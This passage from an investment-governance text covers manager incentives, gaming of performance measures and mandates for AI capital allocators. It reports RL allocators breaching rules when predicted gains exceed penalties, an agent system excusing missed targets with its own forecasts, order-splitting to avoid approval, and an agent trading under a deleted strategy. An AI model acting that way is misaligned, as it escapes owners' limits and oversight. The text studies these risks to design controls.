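| 4% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| 8% | 29.8% | 10.8% |

*Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) looked for this behaviour in 334 growth-oriented American mutual funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year tended to increase their volatility in the rest of the year more than funds that were ahead. The effect grew stronger as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance.

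Busse (2001) repeated the exercise with daily returns, and the effect disappeared. He traced the earlier result to a bias in volatility estimates based on monthly returns. Such estimates are also very noisy. If a fund's true tracking error is 2 percent, 95 percent of estimates based on six monthly returns will fall between about 0.8 and 3.2 percent.

Evidence of risk shifting is also weak among hedge funds, where it should be easiest to find because managers take a share of the gains and none of the losses. Managers who had done well reduced their risk, but there was little sign that those who had done poorly but survived raised theirs.

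Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) offer a way to reconcile the findings. After a bad start, a manager who fears dismissal may become more cautious, while one with a secure job and a large possible bonus may gamble. Kempf and colleagues found that losing mutual funds reduced risk relative to the winners when the danger of dismissal mattered more than pay, and increased it when pay mattered more. An owner therefore has to test whether a losing manager is gambling rather than assume it.

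The owner can check whether the manager's trades or market volatility raised the portfolio's risk by running today's holdings and those of six months ago through the same risk model. Suppose the manager's forecast tracking error has risen from 2 to 4 percent. If the old holdings would also produce about 4 percent in today's markets, volatility caused the rise. If they would produce 2.1 percent, the manager's trades did. The owner doesn't need a long history of returns for this comparison, but does need the old holdings and a reliable risk model.

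Basak, Pavlova and Shapiro, in *Offsetting the Incentives*, studied a manager that benefits when good relative performance attracts new money. In their model, limiting how far the manager may deviate from a benchmark can reduce its incentive to gamble. In a related model (2007), they found that a manager gambling to finish ahead may raise or lower the portfolio's volatility, depending on its risk tolerance. For example, a losing manager might sell shares and hope that the market falls, which would look like caution to an owner that watches only total volatility.

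In the table, a cap of 3 percent leaves the manager an 8 percent chance of catching up and almost no chance of a disaster, while a cap of 8 percent would not affect the manager at all. To be useful, such a limit has to be fairly close to the risk the manager normally runs, but then a rise in market volatility can push an honest manager over it. A compromise is a soft limit on the change in tracking error. If the manager's own trades raised tracking error by more than half, it would have to explain the increase.

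Asset owners have reason to ask why a manager has increased risk, even when it stays within its limits. Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2011) found that mutual funds that increased their risk later performed worse than funds that kept it stable, which doesn't fit well with the explanation that the manager has found more opportunities.

The owner can also remove the December deadline by judging results over rolling three-year periods, though this delays dismissing a bad manager. Or it can make the fee symmetric, so that the manager loses as much for trailing the benchmark as it would earn for beating it by the same amount. Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero (2021), in *Carrot and Stick*, found that tying fees symmetrically to a suitable benchmark could bring a fund close to the owner's preferred risk and preserve nearly all the value of the manager's information. A symmetric fee works only if the manager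 has enough money at stake to cover the penalties.

### Selling insurance against rare disasters

Foster and Young (2007), in *Hedge Fund Wizards*, invented a manager called Oz to show how to produce excellent results without skill. Oz raises $100 million and finds an event with a one-in-ten chance of happening this year, such as a stock market crash or a hurricane in Florida. For $11 million, he sells options that will cost him $110 million if the event happens. He then puts $110 million in Treasury bills paying 4 percent, enough to cover the obligation, and has $1 million left for an office.

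If the event doesn't happen, the fund reports a gross return of 15.4 percent and Oz collects more than $4 million in fees. If it does, the option holders take the $110 million and the investors lose about 95 percent of their money. The expected return is about 4.4 percent, hardly more than Treasury bills pay.

Oz can repeat the trade every year. The chance of avoiding disaster for five years is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. Suppose that 10 of 100 managers can really earn such returns and the other 90 make the same trade as Oz. After five years, all 10 skilled managers and about 53 of the others still have perfect records, so an owner who picks one of them has only a 16 percent chance of picking a skilled manager.

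The usual measures of risk make Oz look even better. His returns are identical in every good year, so his measured volatility is zero. If he held an index instead of Treasury bills and also sold the insurance, he would beat the index by a constant amount in those years, and his realised tracking error would be zero too.

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, worked out which portfolio has the highest possible Sharpe ratio when the manager can trade options but has no skill. The manager gives up the largest gains and accepts rare large losses in return for a steady income. The paper describes a similar real case, Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that in 1998 boasted of the best Sharpe ratio in its industry. It had apparently sold insurance against a fall in American share prices and told investors that it could lose money only if the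 shares fell by more than 30 percent. The Chicago Art Institute lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

An implausibly high Sharpe ratio is a warning sign. Goetzmann and colleagues calculated the returns that an analyst with perfect foresight would have earned between 1981 and 1999 by buying the better half of the companies in each industry and shorting the worse half. The strategy never had a losing year, but its Sharpe ratio was only 4.26 because its gains varied in size. A manager who claims a higher ratio may be reporting smoothed prices or selling insurance.

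### Why no fee contract screens these managers out

Foster and Young turned Oz's trick into a theorem. In Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, the unskilled manager is called a mimic. To beat a benchmark by 10 percent in a year, a mimic with $100 million sells options that pay out $110 million in a bad event, at a price of $10 million. It holds $110 million of the benchmark as cover. At a fair price, the event has a chance of at most one in eleven, so the mimic survives with a probability of at least 1/1.1. More generally, it can produce any series of yearly results x₁, x₂ … x_T, each measured as a multiple of the benchmark's return, with a probability of at least

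1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T).

For a lead of 10 percent a year over ten years, this is 38.6 percent. The mimic does not need to know how the skilled manager earns its returns. Until the crash, the mimic has the same record, collects the same percentage fees and attracts the same new clients.

| Proposed remedy | Why a mimic can still profit |
|---|---|
| High-water mark: no bonus unless the fund is above its previous peak | The fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses |
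| Bonus paid only after ten years | On $100 million, the final bonus is still worth $43.3 million on average before discounting |
| Manager must invest its own money in the fund | The investment earns the benchmark return on average, and the fees come on top |
| Manager leaves a deposit and forfeits it after a loss | A deposit large enough to deter the mimic also deters the skilled manager |

The deposit's failure is the least obvious. Suppose each manager has to leave $10 million in a safe asset for ten years. A skilled manager that beats the safe return by 10 percent a year could have grown that money to $25.9 million, measured relative to the safe return. It gives up $15.9 million, so it will refuse the contract unless the fees are worth more than that. The mimic has a 61.4 percent chance of losing the deposit, for an expected loss of $6.1 million, and a 38.6 percent chance of collecting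 the fees. It too will accept only if the fees exceed $15.9 million, so a deposit large enough to deter the mimic also deters the skilled manager.

This assumes the mimic doesn't mind risk. Foster and Young answer that a cautious mimic could start several funds with independent gambles, making its total income fairly predictable. The proof also assumes a skilled manager can earn its usual excess return on its own money. The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), concludes that postponed bonuses and clawbacks (taking back earlier pay) fail unless the investor can also see the manager's positions and strategy.

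Pay can still influence managers who have real skill but might prefer to gamble. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (2015) proposes long-term contracts in which the payment dates shift with the manager's cumulative performance. The drawbacks are the contract's complexity and the long commitment it requires.

### A measure that resists manipulation

Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, written with Goetzmann and Spiegel, proposed a score that a manager without information cannot expect to raise by departing from the benchmark. According to Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, the formula is

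Θ = 1/[(1 − ρ)Δt] × ln{average of [(1 + r)/(1 + r_f)]^(1 − ρ)},

where r is the fund's return in each period, r_f the return on cash, Δt the length of a period in years and ρ the investor's aversion to risk, usually between 2 and 4. The result is the certain yearly return above cash that an investor would find as attractive as the fund. A large loss lowers it far more than many small gains raise it. Every period counts in the same way, so a manager cannot improve its expected score by moving into cash after a lucky start, a trick that works with the Sharpe ratio.

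Suppose cash earns nothing and two managers have the following results over five years.

| | Ordinary manager | Insurance seller |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly returns | 30 gains of 4.45% and 30 losses of 3.49% | 59 gains of 1% and one loss of 30% |
| Average monthly return | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| Monthly volatility | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Score with ρ = 3 | 3.0% a year | 1.2% a year |

The two managers have the same Sharpe ratio, but the insurance seller's score is less than half as high. One month before the loss, that score would have been almost 12 percent. The measure is manipulation-proof on average across good and bad outcomes, but it does not reflect losses that haven't happened yet.

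Basing the fee on the score does not solve the owner's problem either. After a crash, the score can fall without limit, but the manager can lose only the fee and whatever is left of any deposit.

Brown and colleagues (2010) turned the measure into a warning sign called the doubt ratio. As Rácz explains, it estimates how afraid of risk an investor would have to be to pick the fund's pattern of returns, and is roughly

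2 × average excess return / variance + 1.

A share fund that earns 0.5 percent a month above cash has a ratio of about 7 if its monthly volatility is 4 percent, and about 157 if its volatility is 0.8 percent. Brown and colleagues found 34 hedge funds out of 1,710 with ratios significantly above 150, and other statistical tests for manipulation also flagged 27 of the 34. An owner can use a high ratio to decide which managers to question, but it isn't proof of manipulation, because a real low-risk strategy would also produce one.

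Those questions should be about positions. For Oz's fund, a list of the options sold would show an obligation of $110 million on a $100 million account. A test of the fund's losses in a 30 percent fall in shares would miss that obligation if the options insured against a hurricane. The owner can instead add up the most the account could owe on every option it has sold, whatever the event, and cap the total at, say, 5 percent of the account.

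This cap would also prohibit some legitimate strategies, and managers can get around it. Andrew Lo showed in 2001 that a manager can reproduce the effect of selling options by trading the underlying assets. Selling credit default swaps, which insure a lender against default, has a similar payoff, so the cap has to include them. The owner may not be able to run the test in an opaque pooled fund, which is a reason to accept a lower expected return in a separate account.

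Such a manager may be sincere. Foster and Young point out that someone who mistakes good luck for skill exposes investors to the same losses as a swindler does. The owner therefore needs to establish how much the portfolio could lose, but doesn't need to determine the manager's motive.

### The riskiest assets a category allows

Holding a risky bond is like selling insurance. The investor collects extra interest in most years and loses heavily if the borrower defaults. Rating rules are supposed to limit this risk, but a manager can follow them and still buy the highest-yielding bonds in each rating class.

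In *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*, Becker and Ivashina (2015) found that American insurance companies followed capital rules while taking more of the risk the rules were meant to limit. The rules made insurers prefer highly rated bonds, but within each rating class they favoured bonds that had higher yields and cost more to insure against default. They did so most in economic expansions, and especially when the capital rule constrained them more tightly. These bonds went on to have more volatile returns and did not perform better.

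Suppose BBB bonds yield 1.5 percentage points more than government bonds in the benchmark and 2.1 points more in the manager's portfolio. On $100 million, the manager earns an extra $600,000 a year, and after five calm years it is about 3 points ahead. If a panic then doubles both spreads, the manager's yields rise 0.6 points more than the benchmark's. With a duration of five years, its portfolio falls about 3 points more, which erases the lead even if nobody defaults.

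An owner can check whether a manager is taking extra risk within the mandate's rating and maturity limits by comparing the portfolio's yield with that of benchmark bonds of the same rating and maturity. If the manager has beaten the benchmark by about as much as the extra yield, it probably did so by taking more risk. The mandate could cap the portfolio's spread at 1.2 times that of comparable benchmark bonds. A ratio works better than a fixed number of points because it stays the same when all spreads double. However, a cap could also limit purchases of bonds that have high yields because the market has underpriced them, which are the bonds the owner hired the manager to find.

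A fund may also report safer holdings than it has. *Don't Take Their Word for It* (Chen, Cohen and Gurun, 2021) compared the credit quality that American bond funds reported to Morningstar, a firm that rates funds, with the holdings they disclosed. Morningstar classified up to 31.4 percent of funds as safer than their holdings justified. These funds appeared to outperform their supposedly similar peers, but their performance was mediocre compared with funds of the same actual risk. They also received better ratings and attracted more money.

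Morningstar disputed the charge and attributed the discrepancies largely to differences in method, including how to treat bonds without a rating in the data. For example, a portfolio with $85 million in investment-grade bonds, $5 million in high yield and $10 million in unrated bonds is 95 percent investment grade if the unrated bonds count as investment grade, 85 percent if they count only toward the total, and 94 percent if the calculation leaves them out.

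The testable rating rule described earlier avoids this dispute because it does not count unrated bonds as investment grade. To apply the rule to the custodian's list, the owner of a separate account needs some staff time and a subscription to the ratings.

### Managing to the comparison

A manager can also move into a group of weaker competitors without changing its risk, much as some funds replace their benchmarks. LeCompte, Cohen, Kim and So (2024) studied the years around June 2002, when Morningstar began rating funds within each style, and found that equity funds adjusted their holdings to move into style categories with low benchmarks. An owner that keeps its manager's original benchmark is protected, unless it also uses the fund's star rating to decide whom to hire.

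Managers can also exploit the date on which a fund is valued. If a fund has 5 percent of its assets in a small company's shares, and the manager buys enough more of them on the last afternoon of the month to raise their price by 4 percent, the fund's reported value rises by 0.2 percent. The gain usually vanishes when the buying stops. Kim (2020), in *Do Mutual Funds Manipulate Star Ratings?*, found that managers inflated month-end values like this when their funds were close to the cutoff for a better rating. The rating upgrades then brought in new money.

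After regulators began to watch the ends of quarters and years more closely, much of this trading moved to other month-ends. An owner can check whether the portfolio's value jumps on the last day of a period and falls back the next day. It can also make the trick harder by calculating performance from average values over several days, or by choosing some valuation dates at random and announcing them afterwards. Both methods require more valuations and make the manager's results harder to compare with published index returns for calendar months.

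## Writing a mandate for an AI capital allocator

Some investors have begun to give AI systems the discretion they used to give only to human managers. The clearest examples so far are individuals with small brokerage accounts, but asset managers and banks are experimenting too.

### What is in use in late 2026

The controls a mandate needs depend on how much the system may do by itself. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) distinguishes four levels of authority, and the same model can work at any of them.

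| Level | What the system does with a portfolio | What the owner has to control |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Finds and summarises information | Whether the information is accurate |
| Recommend | Proposes an allocation | How a person tests the proposal before acting on it |
| Act with approval | Carries out a rebalancing that a person has approved | Whether the orders match what the person approved |
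| Act autonomously | Rebalances without asking | Every order, before it reaches the market |

Most asset managers have not handed their investment decisions to AI. The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager* cites a February survey by the consultancy Mercer, in which 55 percent of asset managers worldwide said AI was part of the investment process in at least one strategy. Using AI this way can involve very little delegation. One fund founder quoted in the article uses AI for research, stress tests and comparing funds, but makes the investment decisions himself.

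According to their makers, a few products go further. In summer 2026, Ai Funds launched an exchange-traded fund, a pooled fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange. The company's chief executive says that its own AI agent makes the investment decisions instead of helping a portfolio manager make them. As in any pooled fund, investors cannot add their own guidelines.

Brokers including Robinhood and Webull now let private investors connect AI agents such as Claude or Codex to their accounts, and the agents can then buy and sell without further approval, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Moomoo introduced agent trading in April, and its US chief executive estimates that agents could account for about 20 percent of its trading volume by the end of the year. The estimate may be optimistic, since he has a product to promote.

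Robinhood keeps the agent's portfolio in a dedicated account and notifies the customer of every trade, which is a basic mandate. A customer who puts $3,000 in the account cannot lose more than that if the agent can only buy shares, but could lose more if it can also borrow or sell options.

NDTV Profit reported that JPMorgan strategists built eight agents, using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, that moved money between shares and bonds as growth and inflation changed. In simulations of the past two decades, the best agent beat a 60/40 portfolio by 0.7 percentage points a year with lower volatility. But recent language models are trained on text that describes the 2008 crash, so a simulation that includes 2008 cannot show how they would have performed without that information. The strategists cautioned against relying on such results and remained wary of letting an agent decide the allocation.

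### Which parts of a human mandate still work

Limits and monitoring carry over best to an AI allocator because they apply to orders and holdings. A 5 percent cap on one issuer works the same way whether a person or a program places the order. The other parts of the contract mainly affect the firm that deploys the system.

| Part of a human mandate | With an AI capital allocator |
|---|---|
| Asset lists, caps and risk limits | Work as before, provided something outside the system checks them |
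| Custody and reporting | Work as before, but there may be far more decisions to review |
| Fee | Gives the firm a reason to build and supervise the system well |
| Reputation and fear of dismissal | Affect the firm and its staff |
| Duty of care | Requires the firm to choose, test and supervise the system carefully |
| Liability for losses | Falls on the person or firm that uses the system |

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, stresses that a software agent is not a legal person, so the human or institution behind it remains responsible for what it does. But one firm may supply the agent's model, another its data and a third its connection to the market, so each can blame the others if a trade goes wrong. The mandate should therefore name one firm that answers to the owner for all of them.

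A training objective or a written prompt takes the place of pay. Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, set out the difference formally. Unlike a human manager, who weighs pay against effort, the AI system in their model has no interests of its own and simply chooses

a = the action in A that makes F(a | I) as large as possible,

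where F is the objective it has received, A the set of permitted actions and I the information it has. Nobody needs to pay it more to make it do its research. But the owner now has to get F, A and I right, and has to test whether the real system follows them, which the model assumes.

### What the owner leaves out

No contract covers every circumstance. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared this problem to specifying an AI system's objective. Custom, common sense and the courts fill many of the gaps in contracts between people, but a system that maximises a written objective does not automatically take any of these influences into account.

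In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's (2020) principal-agent model, the principal cares about several things that compete for the same resources, but the objective it gives the AI system includes only some of them. As the system pursues the objective, it takes resources away from everything the objective omits. Under certain conditions, the harm to the principal has no limit. The principal does better if it can revise the objective as it sees the results.

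Suppose an owner tells an allocator to maximise the expected return on $100 million while keeping volatility at or below 10 percent. Two funds meet the volatility limit. One pays out within a day and has an expected return of 5 percent, while the other allows withdrawals only once a year and has an expected return of 6 percent. The allocator puts all the money in the second fund, and in March the owner cannot pay $8 million of pensions. A rule requiring at least 20 percent in the first fund would have covered the pensions and reduced the expected return by $200,000 a year. The allocator's return forecasts were correct, so better forecasts would not have prevented the shortfall.

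A modern language model has been trained on a great deal of text about pension funds and might well infer that this one needs cash, so it is better at filling gaps than the system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. But as Kurz and colleagues point out, it may silently fill them with assumptions that do not fit the client. An owner can reduce this risk by listing the facts the system needs and requiring it to stop and ask if one is missing.

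### An investment policy for 44 agents

In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) use an investment policy statement to govern a system of 44 specialised AI agents. One agent assesses the economy, and others forecast the return on each asset class. Another 21 construct portfolios by different methods, then review and vote on one another's work. An agent acting as chief risk officer reports on each portfolio, and one acting as chief investment officer combines the portfolios and writes a memo to the human investment committee.

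The table compares the policy with the result of a single run in March 2026.

| Rule | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only 18 listed asset classes | Hard | Kept |
| Tracking error of at most 6 percent against a 60/40 benchmark | Hard | Kept, at 2.41 percent |
| Return of 3 to 4 points above inflation | Soft | An expected return of 6.87 percent before inflation |
| Volatility of 8 to 12 percent | Soft | Missed, at 7.54 percent |
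| A fall of no more than 25 percent from an earlier peak | Soft | Missed, at 25.6 percent in a simulation of 1996 to 2026 |

The tracking-error limit hardly restrained the system, which could have taken about two and a half times as much active risk. The system narrowly missed two of the three soft targets. Ang and colleagues present the run as an illustration rather than evidence of good performance. They also point out that the portfolio's simulated loss was smaller than the benchmark's 34.3 percent mainly because the portfolio held fewer shares.

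Their policy lets the agents miss a soft target if doing so better serves its overriding objective. In the March run, the risk agent flagged the low volatility, but the investment agent accepted it because the system had judged that the economy was late in its cycle. The committee could still object when it read the memo. But the system had both missed the target and made the forecast that justified missing it, much as a manager might use its own market view to excuse a missed limit.

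A named person should accept each miss of a soft limit before the system trades, so that the limit has some force. Ang and colleagues suggest requiring the committee to record its response to each deviation, partly because people who monitor automated systems tend to stop paying attention. Their system completes a run in minutes, so an owner could run it every trading day. If it missed two targets each time, the committee would have to judge about 500 explanations a year, which could be too many. The owner could accept minor misses in advance, such as volatility down to 7 percent, and have the system refer only larger ones to the committee.

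The policy also does not specify which period to simulate for the 25 percent limit, and a simulation that began after the 2008 crash would probably have shown a smaller loss. One of the agents produces the estimates used to calculate tracking error, so the owner should have someone else recalculate it with a separate model.

Another agent, the meta agent, compares past forecasts with actual returns and rewrites the other agents' instructions and code. It cannot change the policy or the compliance files, and a person has to approve any change above a set size. Smaller changes need no approval, but many of them could add up to a large one. An owner could therefore limit the total change allowed between human reviews.

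Ang and colleagues argue that institutions can govern AI agents with the investment policy they already have, without creating a new framework. All three co-founded the firm Altbridge and have a commercial interest in persuading institutions of this. Their own example suggests that an ordinary policy needs at least a few additions, including rules on who may excuse a missed target, which model measures the risk and what the AI system may change about itself.

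### Three ways to impose a rule

An owner can penalise breaches during training, train the system to satisfy the rules directly, or have separate software block any order that would break a rule. *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, a paper by Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues for a conference in November 2026, provides evidence on all three.

The allocators used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher reward. Each divided its money every day among ten exchange-traded funds holding shares, bonds, gold or silver. Training used data from 2005 to 2020, and the test ran from January 2021 to May 2026.

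The mandate had six rules, whose limits changed with the state of the market. Shares had to make up 40 to 80 percent of the portfolio in a bull market, 15 to 50 percent in a bear market and no more than 30 percent in a crisis, so no fixed portfolio could comply all the time.

| How the rules were imposed | Days in breach | Breaches in a 252-day year | Total return over the test | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
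| Not at all (two versions) | 96–98% | 242–247 | 92–116% | 0.69–0.76 |
| Penalty in training | 33.4% | 84 | 59% | 0.74 |
| Learned constraint | 4.8% | 12 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Applied to every allocation from outside | 0% | 0 | 58% | 0.80 |

The last row is for a simple formula that starts with equal amounts in all ten funds and adjusts them to fit the rules. It shows what outside enforcement can achieve, but not how the trained allocators would have performed with such a check.

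Penalizing breaches in training discourages them but does not rule them out. Suppose each day in breach lowers the allocator's reward by as much as losing 0.05 percent of return would. If the allocator predicts that the forbidden shares will earn an extra 0.08 percent that day, holding them raises its expected reward. A larger penalty makes this happen less often, but the allocator still gains by breaking the rule whenever the extra return it predicts exceeds the penalty.

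The learned constraint makes compliance a direct aim of training. At each step the method draws eight possible allocations from the system, scores them against a smoothed version of the rules and estimates the probability P that the system's allocation will comply. Training then minimises

ordinary training loss + λ × (−ln P),

where λ sets how much compliance counts. The added term is 0.11 × λ when P is 90 percent and 2.3 × λ when P is 10 percent, so the pressure is strongest when the system is likely to break the rules. Yıldız and colleagues found that raising λ reduced breaches steeply at first, but that the rate then levelled off at around 5 percent.

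A rate of 4.8 percent is a large improvement but still far too high for a hard limit. It amounts to about 12 breaches a year, all of them active, since the allocator chooses its weights every day. Half of the breaches were deeper than about 4.6 percentage points, or $4.6 million on a $100 million account. Breaches were also more frequent in crises, when they could do the most harm. The allocator broke the rules on about 25 percent of the 97 crisis days, though this figure varied widely between training runs. A portfolio that kept equal amounts in all ten funds was in breach on only 7.2 percent of days, all of them during crises.

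Yıldız and colleagues agree that a real system needs a check on every order, and they see the learned constraint as a way to leave that check less to correct. In a crisis, the allocator given the market's state but no rules held an average of 68 percent in shares, so a check would have had to cut 38 percentage points to meet the 30 percent cap. The allocator trained on the rules held 23 percent. This is a sensible argument for combining the two methods, but the simple formula complied fully and earned more for its risk than any of the allocators trained to comply. The test covered only one set of rules and one period and ignored trading costs, so it doesn't establish whether the extra training is worthwhile.

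Blocking an order isn't always enough. If the market moves from bull to crisis, a portfolio with 50 percent in shares is over the lower crisis limit, and rejecting the allocator's next order doesn't bring it back under. The mandate needs a fallback portfolio and someone with authority to move the money into it.

Rules that depend on the market's state also give power to whoever identifies that state. In this study, a statistical model identified the state, and the breach rates were calculated as if its labels were correct. If the model labelled a crisis a bull market, an allocator with 60 percent in shares would count as compliant. An owner that writes rules like these should be the one to choose the model, or should have an independent party run it.

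An allocator can also comply perfectly while barely responding to the market. When Yıldız and colleagues made the rules for the three market states overlap more, breaches fell to zero, but the allocator kept nearly the same portfolio throughout. It had found one mix that satisfied the rules for all three states. Before training, an owner can check whether such a mix exists and decide whether it would be content to hold that mix permanently.

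### What goes missing between client, manager and AI

An outside check can enforce only the instructions it is given. In private wealth management, the client tells the manager what they need and the manager then instructs the AI system, so information can be lost at either step.

Kurz and colleagues give the example of an entrepreneur who has sold a business and has €4 million to invest. A bill will fall due within a year, and it could be €0.2 million or €1.8 million.

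| Portfolio | Money available within a year | Combined score for return and liquidity |
|---|---|---|
| A | €0.4 million | 18 |
| B | €1.2 million | 36 |
| C | €2.0 million | 27 |

Portfolio B is best if the bill is €0.2 million, but only C can cover a bill of €1.8 million. If the bill is the larger one and the system chooses B, the client is €0.6 million short. The client may have failed to mention the bill, the manager may have left it out of the instructions, or the system may have ignored it. Kurz and colleagues call these losses disclosure, translation and execution, and separate them as follows:

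total loss = [V(a₀) − V(a_D)] + [V(a_D) − V(a_T)] + [V(a_T) − V(a_X)].

V is the value of a decision under the full, authorised mandate. The best decision is a₀ with complete information, a_D given what the client disclosed, and a_T given what the manager passed on. The system's actual decision is a_X. Value can be lost at each step from a₀ to a_X, but testing the software can reveal only the last loss, V(a_T) − V(a_X).

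They then altered the instructions in eight invented cases, based on four mandates, and had an optimiser follow them exactly.

| Change to the instructions | Effect in the eight cases |
|---|---|
| Leave out the client's liabilities | Two choices broke the liquidity rule |
| Leave out the manager's costs and available hours | Two choices needed more supervision than the manager could provide |
| Give the client's interests a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.85 to 0.98 | Four choices changed, but broke no rule |

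The wrong weight is the hardest error to catch, because all four altered choices would pass a compliance check. To catch it, someone has to compare the system's objective with the one the client and manager agreed on.

The style of the instructions mattered much less. In a separate test, AI systems received the same content as ordinary professional prose or in one of two versions that were more formal. Each version led to the correct decision in all 32 cases. The systems had the same calculators and approval checks, so style might still matter without them.

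The weight exists because Kurz and colleagues include the manager's own interests in the objective. They argue that those interests affect the service anyway, for example through the options the manager offers, and that a reviewer can challenge them more easily when they are written down. But in six of the eight cases, the agreed weights led to a more expensive service than the one best for the client. By the study's own measure, this cost the client between €1,178 and €2,264 and earned the manager between €3,062 and €10,381. A client could reasonably ask to see the weight and then refuse it.

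Faithful execution does not protect the client from a bad forecast either. When Kurz and colleagues applied the actual exchange rates and bond yields of 2022, clients were about €78,000 worse off on average than with the reference service, which held cash, while the manager still earned about €8,800 more. The client figures also rely on invented growth scenarios, and the study appeared in the journal of an institute where three of its authors work, so it is more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for estimating the amounts.

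### Signed mandates that a machine can enforce

Much of a mandate for an AI system can be written as data that other software enforces. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a design in which the owner digitally signs a file listing what an agent may do. The agent can reach the outside world only through a separate program that checks each request against the file. The system is still being built and has no test results.

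| Term | Example for a trading agent |
|---|---|
| Scope | May buy or sell ten named funds |
| Limit on each request | No order above $2 million |
| Ceiling | No more than $5 million of purchases a day |
| Approval | A person confirms any order above $500,000 |
| Expiry | The authority ends after 90 days |
| Revocation | The owner can withdraw it at any time |

The program rejects any request that the file does not expressly permit. It also rejects requests if the signature is invalid, the authority has expired or the program's list of revoked mandates is too old. No language model takes part in this decision, so an agent cannot use persuasion to get past the limit. An agent that may delegate to another can pass on no more authority than it has.

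The ceiling prevents an agent from avoiding the approval rule indefinitely by splitting its orders. To buy $6 million of a fund, an agent could place fifteen orders of $400,000, each small enough to need no approval. The program would allow the first twelve, worth $4.8 million, and reject the thirteenth.

These checks cannot replace the usual pre-trade check. In Racioppi's design, the rules apply to the details of a request and to running totals such as the amount spent. The rules do not calculate what the portfolio would look like after the trade, so an order well within its own limit could still break an issuer cap. The owner needs a second program that has the holdings data and can calculate tracking error.

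Gong proposes a similar division for agents that control digital wallets. Spending caps, permitted assets, time limits and revocation should be implemented as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still work if the agent misbehaves. Questions that require interpretation, such as whether a permitted counterparty is also suitable, need records and a person the agent can refer them to. Racioppi acknowledges that a signed mandate limits an agent's authority but cannot ensure good judgement.

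### A sample mandate

This sample mandate is for a $100 million pension account that a firm manages with an autonomous AI system. The numbers are illustrative. The tracking-error limit is hard for the system's own orders and soft for breaches caused by market movements.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | The manager answers to the owner for the AI system, including any models and data from other firms. |
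| Objective | Beat a benchmark of 60 percent world shares and 40 percent government bonds by 0.5 points a year after costs, and always keep enough cash to pay pensions. |
| Authority | The system may trade the ten index funds in Schedule A. It may not borrow, sell short, sell options or delegate its authority. |
| Hard limits | Shares stay between 50 and 70 percent at the time of each order. No order may leave less than $10 million that the manager can turn into cash within a day. |
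| Tracking error | No order may take forecast tracking error above 2 percent on the custodian's model. If markets push it above 2 percent, the manager reports this within one business day, and the system may place only orders that reduce it. |
| Soft limits | Volatility of 7 to 12 percent and monthly turnover of up to 5 percent. The system may not place an order that would miss either until the owner's investment officer accepts the reason in writing. |
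| Ceilings | $2 million for each order and $5 million of purchases a day. A named person at the manager must approve anything larger. |
| Order check | Software that the system cannot alter tests each order, together with all unfinished orders, against the custodian's holdings. It blocks any order that it cannot test. |
| Missing information | If a price is more than one day old, or the system lacks a fact listed in Schedule B, it places no order and asks the named person. |
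| Changes | The objective, prompts, tools and model version in Schedule C are part of this mandate. The manager may change them only after repeating the agreed tests and obtaining the owner's written consent. |
| Records | The manager keeps every order, its inputs, the model version and the stated reason for seven years. The owner receives the custodian's data directly. |
| Losses | The manager repays any loss from an order that breaks a hard limit. The owner keeps any gain. |
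| Expiry and revocation | The system's authority ends after 90 days unless the owner renews it. The owner can revoke it at any time, and the order check must then block all new orders within one minute. |
| Fallback | If the authority ends, or the order check blocks all trading for a full day, the named person moves the account to the benchmark mix within five business days. |

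## Auditing an AI capital allocator

The sample mandate requires the manager to keep a record of every order, its inputs, the model version and the stated reason, and to retain it for seven years. An auditor of an AI system can rerun the rule checks on every order and test a copy of the system in a recreated past situation to see what it does, whereas an auditor of a human manager can only check a sample of such records and ask people what they remember.

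| Step | Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the version | Codes identifying the model, prompt and policy file behind each order | The owner had approved the system that traded | Whether the system was any good |
| Replay the rule checks | Recorded orders, holdings and prices | Each order conformed to the coded policy | Whether the policy was sound and the inputs true |
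| Test the holdings | The custodian's and broker's records | The account was within its limits | Why it was |
| Look for conduct that defeats the rules' purpose | Holdings, and experiments on a copy of the system | Its choices respond to things they should not | Situations nobody tried |
| Add up exposure across agents | All of the owner's accounts together | The total was within the owner's limits | What other owners' agents hold |

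### Which version acted

An AI allocator can change overnight if someone edits its prompt or the supplier updates the model. The log should include a fingerprint of the prompt, tools and policy file with every order. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. The auditor calculates fingerprints from the approved files and compares them with those in the log. If 40 of a month's 600 orders carry the fingerprint of a draft prompt that the owner never saw, those orders broke the mandate's clause on changes, even if all of them were within the investment limits.

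This doesn't work for a model that another company hosts, because the manager never has the file and has to rely on the version name the supplier reports. As a partial substitute, the manager can give the model the same test cases every week and look for a shift in the answers.

The fingerprints should cover everything the model received, including any notes it keeps from earlier sessions. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, found one trading agent that ran 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy someone had deleted. The agent was still citing the strategy three weeks after the deletion. An auditor who looked only at the current settings would not have found the instructions behind those trades.

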